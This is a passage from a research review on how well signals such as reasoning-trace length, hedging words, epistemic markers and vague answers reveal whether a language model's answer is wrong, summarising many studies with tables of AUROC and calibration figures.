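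Developers and researchers cap how much a model may write, so some responses are wrong only because the model reached the cap before giving an answer. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, yet 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's AIME responses with reasoning on contained no answer, which is more than a quarter of its errors. On MATH-500, such responses made up only about a tenth of errors. Devic and colleagues set a much lower cap of 4,096 tokens in their main experiments, which could have inflated the AUROC of length in the models that write most. In a separate run with twice that cap, the AUROC of length still averaged 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.595 for the assistant, so the cap can't explain the whole gap.

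None of these comparisons shows that the model lacked a fact. In mathematics, a model can have learned every rule it needs and still make a mistake, and a long trace may mean only that it continued reasoning after the mistake. Trivia questions require little reasoning, so a longer trace is a more plausible sign of missing knowledge there.

### Adding length without adding information

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small, excluding responses that hit the length cap. On each of four benchmarks, the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers. The distributions still overlapped heavily, and trace length distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.686.

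The researchers then sorted the responses into ten groups by length and compared only those within the same group. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, but much of that drop results from the grouping itself, as in the similar test by Agnimo and colleagues. The effect on other signals is more informative. The AUROC of TokUR, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its weights are slightly disturbed, fell by 0.094, while that of semantic entropy fell by only 0.018. TokUR apparently detected errors partly by tracking length.

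They also changed the length of a trace directly. They recorded Gemma 4's answers to 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, with an empty trace. Then they filled the trace with a count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, and put the same answer after it. They repeated this at 100 lengths, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked each time that the model would still have given that answer.

Uncertainty measures that add up a value for every token rose steadily as the count grew, while measures that average over tokens moved towards the low uncertainty of the counting itself. The same answer could therefore look more or less doubtful depending on whether the measure summed or averaged, though the model had learned nothing new about snow. The check on the answer doesn't prove that the model's confidence stayed exactly the same, since its first choice could survive a small change. But the experiment does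 show that length is a useful sign of uncertainty only when the model decides how much to write.

Users and developers often influence when a model stops reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, note that prompts and trained settings can shorten a trace, and that a shorter trace may only show that the model stopped sooner. A length threshold chosen under one setting could therefore be useless under another.

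### Words inside the trace

Devic and colleagues looked for words that tend to appear where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. They call these "forking tokens" because the text could easily have gone another way at those points. For OpenThinker2, they counted how often the 50 words with the widest spread on each benchmark appeared and got an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. The best single word was "maybe" on seven of the ten benchmarks and "Alternatively" on two. For Skywork-OR1, it was usually "perhaps". On TriviaQA, the number of times OpenThinker2 wrote "maybe" had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.810 for length.

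These single words look better than they would in practice, because the researchers picked the best of 50 after seeing the results. A fixed list of six ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") scored within about 0.02 of length in all four reasoning models with the first two prompts. In the ordinary assistant, the list averaged below 0.6. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier looked for cues to accuracy in traces from two models on two benchmarks, one so hard that accuracy was under 10%. Devic and colleagues found that length also becomes less informative where models are mostly wrong.

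The number of forking tokens in a trace correlated strongly with its length, and using the count alongside length raised OpenThinker2's average AUROC only from 0.728 to 0.739. Althoubi therefore argues that hedge counts are a proxy for length. After his statistical correction for length, Qwen3-8B's count did no better than chance on MATH-500. A simpler correction, dividing the count by length, reduced the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611, which suggests that the count may carry a little information beyond length.

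Braun and colleagues found an even weaker signal when they used a published list of uncertainty terms instead of words drawn from the traces. The number of different listed terms in a trace predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.559 and 0.634, or between 0.521 and 0.586 among traces of similar length. Counting different words is cruder than counting every "maybe", which may partly explain why these results were weaker than the earlier ones. When they subtracted the number of certainty words, the AUROC fell below chance for all three models. Wrong traces tended to contain more certainty words relative to uncertainty words than right ones did, so certainty words in a trace are no reason to trust its answer.

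Wang measured hedges per 1,000 characters, controlling for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On Cortes, hedging did not clearly differ, but the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces. The list of hedges included "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which mark a change in reasoning more than they weaken a claim. A model might write "wait" just before it catches a mistake, so the word can also precede a right answer. *SELFDOUBT* proposes accounting for this by weighing the hedges in a trace against its explicit self-checks.

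A word can predict errors without expressing doubt about the answer. Skywork-OR1's forking tokens include "maybe" and "perhaps", but also "Yeah", "Also" and "outline". At such a word, the model's probability is spread over several continuations, some of which could have led to the same answer.

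## Hedging words

Most people read only a model's final answer, where a word like "probably" is the clearest sign of doubt. If the answers a model marked "probably" were right three times in four on every subject, readers could learn how much to trust them. The word could also reflect the model's own uncertainty, if the model tends to use it for answers that would change if the question were asked again.

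Some researchers ask a model ordinary questions and record any hedges it uses. Others tell the model to hedge when it is unsure, or to put a hedge in every answer. Users mostly see the first kind of hedge, but most research concerns the second, probably in part because models seldom hedge unasked.

### Unprompted hedges

Sadi and colleagues tested five open-weight models whose only instruction was to answer accurately and concisely. Judging from their figures, about one answer in six contained a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was a reason for extra caution. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

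The models also failed to hedge when they had an obvious reason to. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?", which leaves a model to guess which chief the user means. Removing such details raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

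When models express a degree of confidence, their wording can indicate how likely they are to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that separates what the model itself knows, introduced with "as far as I know", from what a supplied text says. This format may encourage hedging, so the hedges aren't strictly unprompted. The table shows how often the "as far as I know" part was right.

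| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No such word | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

In both models, the order is what a reader would expect. However, Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers, and those answers account for about 73% of its errors. Most errors also came without warning in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues.

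### Marker confidence

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, set aside what people take a phrase to mean and measured how often a model is right when it uses it. An epistemic marker is any phrase that expresses a degree of certainty, so the term covers both hedges and boosters. For a given model and dataset,

marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase

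For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana can get a virus. It got 20 of them right, so the marker confidence is 20/31, or 64.5%. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be 17 points higher or lower, so GPT-4o may be no more accurate than a coin toss when it uses the phrase.

A model could use a phrase differently from people and still be informative, as long as it used the phrase consistently. If the model's "fairly certain" answers were always 65% accurate, a program could translate the phrase for the reader. To test this, the researchers asked seven models questions from seven datasets. Their prompt required one marker in every answer, so the results apply to markers that models are told to use. They calculated each phrase's marker confidence on one set of questions and used it as the model's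 confidence on another.

| Average calibration error, in percentage points | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 |
| All seven models | 8.2 | 17.7 |

Marker confidence therefore carries over fairly well to similar questions but much less well to a new subject. When the models gave a percentage, the average error was 16.6 points, so using a table of phrases from a different dataset was slightly less accurate than asking for a number.

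The ranking of each model's phrases by marker confidence also varied between datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation between rankings was 0.21, and the highest, for Qwen2.5-32B, was only 0.37. Rare phrases don't explain this, because the average was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases used at least 100 times. The change of subject doesn't fully explain it either, because the correlation between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems was only 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another.

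Much of the instability comes from differences in question difficulty. Marker confidence rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. A model using the same phrase, such as "fairly certain", makes more errors when the questions are harder. If the phrase had a fixed meaning, the model would use it less often on hard questions but be right just as often when it did.

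Liu, Zong and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely having a phrase that goes with very low accuracy. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had one with a marker confidence below 10%. This criticism seems too harsh, because guessing is right half the time on the three yes-or-no datasets, and the others are multiple-choice. To get 90% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a model would need some information about the right answers.

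### Marker internal confidence

Marker confidence depends on whether answers are right, so it can't show whether a hedge reflects the model's own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* replaces accuracy with consistency. The researchers had each model answer a question once, then 20 more times. For each sentence in the first answer, a judge model scored every later answer 0 if it supported the sentence, 1 if it contradicted it, and 0.5 if it did neither. The model's confidence in the sentence is one minus the average of these scores.

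The marker internal confidence (MIC) of a phrase E is the average confidence of the S sentences that contain it:

MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

If "likely" appears in three sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, its MIC is 0.8.

These hedges were also requested, in a prompt that instructed the models to convey their uncertainty by hedging precisely, with at most one marker per sentence. The table shows the MIC of four hedges for Qwen3-32B on five of the eleven datasets. SimpleQA and PopQA contain questions about obscure facts, MMLU and SciQ contain exam questions, and HaluEval contains responses to check for hallucinations.

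| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Qwen's "probably" means different things on different datasets. In a survey the researchers cite, people typically took the word to mean a 70% chance, which is close to Qwen's usage on PopQA but far below its usage on SciQ. Qwen's answers with "possibly" on SciQ are more consistent than its answers with "probably" on PopQA. Within each dataset, though, answers with "possibly" are always less consistent than those with "probably".

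The researchers measured the stability of these values in several ways. The prediction error is the average distance between each MIC, computed on one set of questions, and the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's MICs within a dataset divided by their mean, so a low value means that the model's markers are hard to tell apart. Rank agreement compares the order of the markers between datasets, as in the earlier study. The researchers treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too, and the last column shows the effect of removing it.

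| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Spread | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
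| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

As with marker confidence, the values carry over better within a dataset (average error 0.12) than between datasets (0.20).

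The two Gemini 3 models have the smallest errors and the smallest spread. A model that nearly always repeats its answer would produce this pattern, because every marker would have a MIC close to 1. Such values are easy to predict, but a reader learns very little from them. The small errors therefore don't necessarily mean that the Gemini 3 models choose their hedges carefully.

Rank agreement averages 0.73, but it falls to 0.39 without the unhedged sentences, and almost to zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of these models therefore distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between one hedge and another. Readers can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from whether it says "probably" or "likely".

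Some of the examples suggest that models hedge simply because the prompt tells them to. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "likely" that the gas in carbonated drinks is carbon dioxide, and none of its 20 further answers disagreed. The extraction of markers is also imperfect. In GPT-5's sentence "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton", the researchers counted "often" as a marker, although it describes frequency rather than doubt about the claim.

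### Faithful response uncertainty

MIC compares a model's hedges only with its own habits. A reader, however, has to interpret each hedge without knowing those habits. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had earlier proposed the measure that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes, which takes the reader into account. Each claim gets a score from 0 to 1 for decisiveness, how likely it would seem to someone who had only the text to go on, and another for confidence, the share of further answers that do not contradict it. For an answer with n claims,

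faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "Kalai is a computer scientist, and I think he was born on 15 June." The first claim sounds certain, so its decisiveness is 1. "I think" might lower the second to 0.7. If none of 20 further answers contradicts the profession but 16 give a different birthday, the model's confidence is 1 for the profession and 0.2 for the birthday. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so faithfulness is 0.75. Without "I think", the second gap would be 0.8 and faithfulness would fall to 0.6. Unnecessary hedging also lowers faithfulness. If the model also wrote "I think" before the profession, that claim would have a gap of 0.3.

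A model that never hedges can score well if the questions are easy and it gives the same answer each time it is asked a question. Weighting each confidence level equally corrects for this, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three early Gemini models on questions with short factual answers. With a plain prompt, none of the five expressed any uncertainty, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers then asked the models to hedge when unsure. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but most stayed below 0.60. The models hedged more, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated less consistent ones flatly.

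The exact scores for requested hedges are uncertain because a language model judged how decisive each answer sounded. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared that method with human ratings of hedges and found a correlation of only 0.21. A different judge and prompt raised it to 0.67. The finding that the models never hedged unless asked is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on fine distinctions between hedges.

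*MetaFaith* used the improved scoring to test 16 newer models on ten datasets and reached a similar conclusion. The models' wording matched their confidence poorly under a plain prompt, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Current leading models still typically score no more than 0.7, so progress since 2024 has been modest.

Any such score also assumes that a hedge means the same thing to every reader. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an expression could convey. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher confidence to the weakest expressions than most other readers did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower confidence to the strongest ones. A gap of 0.1 between decisiveness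 and confidence may therefore only reflect differences between readers.

### Asking for better hedges

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares the hedges models use unprompted with those they use when asked to hedge. The researchers first asked ten models for a full answer of at most one sentence, then added an instruction to hedge if uncertain. A small model trained on human ratings turned the wording of each answer into a confidence score. The table gives the results on SimpleQA.

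| Model | AUROC, unprompted | AUROC, requested | Calibration error, unprompted | Calibration error, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.542 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.484 | 0.342 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.694 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.326 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.297 | 0.193 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.727 | 0.542 |
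| Llama 4 Scout | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.717 | 0.502 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.578 | 0.431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.663 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.467 |

Both measures improved in every model. The average AUROC rose from 0.56, the same as in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, to 0.68. Semantic uncertainty, which requires repeated answers, averaged 0.73 across the eight models with a result for it. A single added sentence therefore closed much of the gap, though it helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. On two easier datasets, the AUROC of the three models tested rose by 0.04 to 0.14. GPT-5's hedges also improved when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering, whether or not the prompt asked for hedges.

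This result is much more hopeful than that of Yona and colleagues, even though the added instruction is the same, word for word. The models are newer, but the measurements also differ. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares hedges with accuracy rather than consistency, and its AUROC counts a refusal as an answer with zero confidence. Yona and colleagues excluded refusals, and found that the instruction raised them from 1% to 10% of replies. Some of the improvement in AUROC may therefore come from models declining to answer more often.

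The calibration error leaves refusals out, but it would fall even if a model hedged its right and wrong answers equally. Models get most SimpleQA questions wrong (GPT-5 Mini is right about 20% of the time), so almost any extra hedging brings their apparent confidence closer to their accuracy. The AUROC of attempted answers alone would be a better test, but the study does not report it.

Asking for a hedge can also affect the answer itself. In the multilingual study, the researchers gave 23 versions of open-weight models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each assigned to its chosen option. The average calibration error of this probability was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the models had to give a hedged answer after seeing five examples. On questions without options, requested hedges had a slightly lower calibration error than the average token probability (0.49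 versus 0.54), but both were poorly calibrated.

More elaborate prompts may do better. *MetaFaith* prompts a model to reflect on its own confidence before it answers. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over those from a simple request for hedges. Developers can also train models to hedge without being asked, which is the aim of work such as *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

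A prompt of this kind doesn't seem to make individual hedges more distinct. The MIC study tried one on four models, telling them that they had "excellent self-awareness" of their confidence. The spread of the MICs fell in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model's wording, as readers perceive it, can therefore match its confidence better while its choice between "possibly" and "probably" reveals even less.

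## Vague answers and other fallbacks

A model that doesn't know the exact date of an event could say "the 1960s" instead of "12 March 1964". The vaguer answer leaves more possibilities open, whereas a hedge keeps the specific claim and weakens the commitment to it. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that adding "probably" to a full date doesn't tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "The 1960s" expresses no doubt, and it can be both certain and true.

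If a model became vague only when it lacked a detail, a vague answer would be a sign of missing knowledge. But it would also be more likely to be right than a specific guess at the same question, so a filter that rejected vague answers would discard many true ones.

### Grading answers at several levels of detail

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so all three answers have the right year. Ordinary grading still counts them as wrong, and semantic entropy would count them as three unrelated answers.

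Their grading scheme, GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), gives each question a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. The grader looks for the most specific one that matches the model's answer. Any match counts as accurate. A match at position i on the list also earns an informativeness score of exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ controls how quickly the value of coarser answers falls. With λ set to 0.5 for illustration, the scores for Bils are:

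| Model's answer | Position matched | Accurate? | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1958 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| December 1958 | 2 | Yes | 0.61 |
| 1958 | 3 | Yes | 0.37 |
| 22 March 1958 | None | No | 0 |
| I don't know | None | Left out | 0 |

The researchers applied the scheme to 12,452 questions about people, places and works. A language model wrote the coarser answers, using short descriptions from the Wikidata knowledge base. In a manual check of 358 answers, all were true, but about 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" in reply to a question about which label represents a singer.

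Decoding with response aggregation (DRAG) is a method for getting less specific answers from a model. It samples several answers to each question, then has a language model write the most specific thing the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing useful. For Bils, this gives "1958".

With Google's PaLM 2-M, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Correct but coarser answers rose from 5% to 20%, and another 7% of replies became "I don't know". Answers correct at the most specific level fell from 45% to about 37%, so DRAG also made some answers vaguer when they would have been exactly right. By these figures, its answers are more informative overall only if a coarser answer is worth more than about half as much as an exact one.

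The paper's headline gain of nearly 20 points is the difference between grading DRAG's answers at every level of specificity and grading the same answers only at the most specific level. When both methods were graded at every level, DRAG improved PaLM 2-M's accuracy on the questions it attempted by only about 11 points over ordinary decoding.

DRAG's accuracy fell steeply as the entity in the question became more obscure when only the most specific answer counted, but levelled off when a correct answer at any level of detail counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain some knowledge of obscure entities, but in less detail. They acknowledge that some of the correct answers may be guesses, since a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name but would probably not get the city right.

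### Do models become vague without being asked?

With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2 rarely gave answers that were correct but coarse, and newer models also tend to give more detail than they can support. Ellinger and Groh asked four models for the birth and death dates of well-known people. They then cut the answers to a single level of detail, which they chose afterwards to get the best results. The last column shows accuracy after they trained the models to choose the level themselves.

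| Model | Accuracy as answered | Accuracy after cutting | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% (century) | 56.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% (year) | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% (year) | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% (year) | 62.6% |

Two thirds of Gemma's wrong answers became correct when the dates were shortened to the year. Some may have been right all along, because a date counted as wrong if it was more precise than Wikidata's record. Still, in many cases Gemma seems to have learned the year but guessed the day.

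*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) is the most direct test of spontaneous vagueness. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know. The researchers took unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", about a real cyclist, and replaced the name with an invented one of a similar kind. They used the Pythia base models, whose training text is public, and confirmed on a sample that the invented names rarely occurred in it.

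Pythia 1.4B and 12B overwhelmingly gave specific completions for both real and invented names. The researchers also compared the probabilities the models assigned to wrong specific completions and to true generic ones, such as "his hometown". Smaller models favoured the generic completions, while larger models favoured the specific ones. Adding context about the person strengthened the preference for specific completions, even though the context didn't include the answer.

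This is weak evidence about assistants, because the Pythia models are base models. In the text they were trained on, biographies almost always follow "was born in" with the name of a place, and rarely with a true but vague phrase like "his hometown".

*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) measures specificity in a wider range of answers, using 16,689 questions and models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek families. Its score runs from 0 to 100, and lower means more specific. For example, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, while "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

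| Average score | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Difference | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

If models give vaguer answers when unsure, we would expect their wrong answers to be vaguer than their correct ones. The wrong answers were slightly more specific, but the questions that models got wrong also called for more specific answers. Relative to the reference answer, wrong answers were vaguer than correct ones, as expected.

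The models' answers varied much less in specificity than the references did. The gap in specificity between reference and answer would therefore grow on questions with very specific references, even if no model ever gave a vaguer answer to be safe. This gap predicted failed responses with an AUROC of only 0.62, and a reader can't calculate it without the correct answer.

There is little evidence that models give vague answers spontaneously. Isolated examples exist, such as "It is very large" in the study of verbose answers, but broader measurements mostly show models giving specific answers. Nobody seems to have given a current assistant matched questions about things it does and doesn't know, then compared how specific its answers were.

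### From repetition to fabrication

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when their knowledge runs out. They wrote 95 list questions that asked for more items than exist. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. They classified each item in the answers as correct, repeated or made up.

The eight Pythia models differ in size but share their training data. The smaller ones mostly repeated earlier items, while the larger ones gave more correct items, repeated less and made up more. Another experiment used prompts about invented subjects, such as the manga drawn by the nonexistent Haru Tanemura. Made-up items rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

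More training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself. Later versions gave more correct items but also more fabricated ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, generally had the same effect. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its tuned version gave fewer items of every kind and often stopped early or changed the subject. The share of fabrications among its items was about the same or slightly higher.

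The trade-off between repetition and fabrication is partly arithmetic. If a list has 25 places but only five correct items, a model that repeats itself less has to fill the remaining places with something else. But the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the requested number of items from the prompt. From smaller to larger Pythia models, average repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and fabrications rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

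Ivgi and colleagues place degenerate text between repetition and fabrication. Such text rewords earlier facts or repeats a pattern with small changes. The evidence for this middle stage is weaker because the researchers didn't count it separately in the list experiments. That evidence comes mainly from biographies, where they divided the number of distinct tokens by the total. Wikipedia texts typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, but the weaker models' biographies dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

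Within a single response, the order is reversed. Pythia 12B almost always listed correct items first, then fabrications, then repeats. An item's late position in a list could therefore be a sign that it is unreliable, even when its wording shows no uncertainty.

These results suggest that stronger models lose repetition, one of the most obvious signs of uncertainty. Readers need to know the subject to spot an invented manga title, while anyone can notice "blue" repeated in a list. Sampling more randomly had a similar effect on Pythia 12B, which repeated itself less, fabricated more and listed fewer correct items. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the models fabricated more.

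All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is hard to be vague when giving a list of names. Llama 3 70B's early stops and GPT-5-mini's frequent refusals on SimpleQA also suggest that models can end up doing something other than fabricating.

### Rewriting claims to be less specific

Several methods make an answer vaguer after the model has written it. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and GPT-4o wrote a claim to cover each set. If a set of answers to a question about the largest US city includes Los Angeles and New York, the claim might be that it is "a coastal city". The researchers then used questions with known answers to decide how large a set must be to reach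 a given accuracy.

On SimpleQA, this made Llama's answers more accurate than GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o had written the vaguer claims, but its own answers had to be specific. One example shows how much detail an answer can lose this way. Llama wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. The vaguer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, and the claim became correct only when it was broadened to all of Ukraine.

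Longer texts contain many claims, some much less certain than others. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models split their own responses into single claims and state their confidence in each. The model then wrote a series of less specific versions of each doubtful claim, and the method kept the most specific version whose confidence was above a chosen threshold. They measured the information retained by counting how many people in Wikidata fit a claim. "Born in London" fits about 20,000 of 12.4 million people and scores 0.39, while "born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28.

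They compared rewriting doubtful claims with deleting them, using the error rate averaged over different amounts of retained information. Across five models, rewriting reduced this rate by 21% on biographies and 13% on other topics. Simply telling the models to match their level of detail to their uncertainty was less effective. The resulting biographies had an error rate 12 percentage points higher than rewritten ones with the same amount of information.

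Rewriting helps less when most claims are already well supported. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, applied a similar method to 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the text kept 94% of its specificity. But the paper's figures imply that the method made only about 260 claims vaguer and deleted 620. Deletion alone raised the share to 98.8% and kept 92% of the specificity, so most of the improvement came from removing claims.

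Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the level of detail as they answer. For dates and places, they sampled 20 answers and found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on, such as a year or a country. They then trained the model to give that value, or "I don't know" if there was none. This can also teach a model to repeat errors it makes consistently.

A model could score well on accuracy alone by always naming just the century, so they also scored how far a correct answer narrows the possibilities. On this scale, a correct full date is worth 1, a correct year about 0.54, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. The three smaller models scored higher after training than they did by always answering at the best single level of detail, although LFM's advantage on dates was negligible. Gemma scored higher when its dates were cut to the year than it did after training.

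After training, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on types of question absent from the training, but it also gave wrong answers to many questions it had previously declined. When the researchers ranked correct answers above refusals and refusals above errors, generic replies such as "an author" beat every model's answers more often than they lost to them, whether or not the model had received the training. A model can therefore look reliable by giving vague answers that are almost useless.

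The training made vagueness a sign of the model's own uncertainty. Ellinger and Groh used token probabilities to compare the questions on which each original model had been least and most confident. The odds that training had made the answer coarser were higher for the least confident quarter in all four models and on all three test sets. They were 11.3 times as high for Qwen on the GRANOLA questions, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on SimpleQA. After they controlled for the length and specificity of the original answer, the link became uncertain in some comparisons, all on TruthfulQA. That benchmark asks about common misconceptions, and a correction may have no obvious coarser version.

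## How preference labels reward or punish hedging and length

Ellinger and Groh built their training examples so that a vaguer answer would reflect doubt, but ordinary preference training isn't designed to do this. If judges tend to mark down hedged answers, the model will learn to hedge less, even on questions it can't answer.

### The bias against hedges in 2024

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to sound overconfident. They compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one also trained with RLHF. They also compared the Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF models used more boosters than hedges.

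Nearly all the prompts asked for a level of certainty or step-by-step reasoning, because at most 5% of answers to a plain prompt contained a hedge or a booster. In a wider test of nine models available in 2023, six used significantly more boosters than hedges, but Claude Instant and the smallest Llama 2 model used more hedges.

Zhou and colleagues then searched four preference datasets for the cause. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%), so the annotators did not favor certainty itself. When one text had a hedge and the other had neither hedges nor boosters, annotators chose the hedged one 9% less often.

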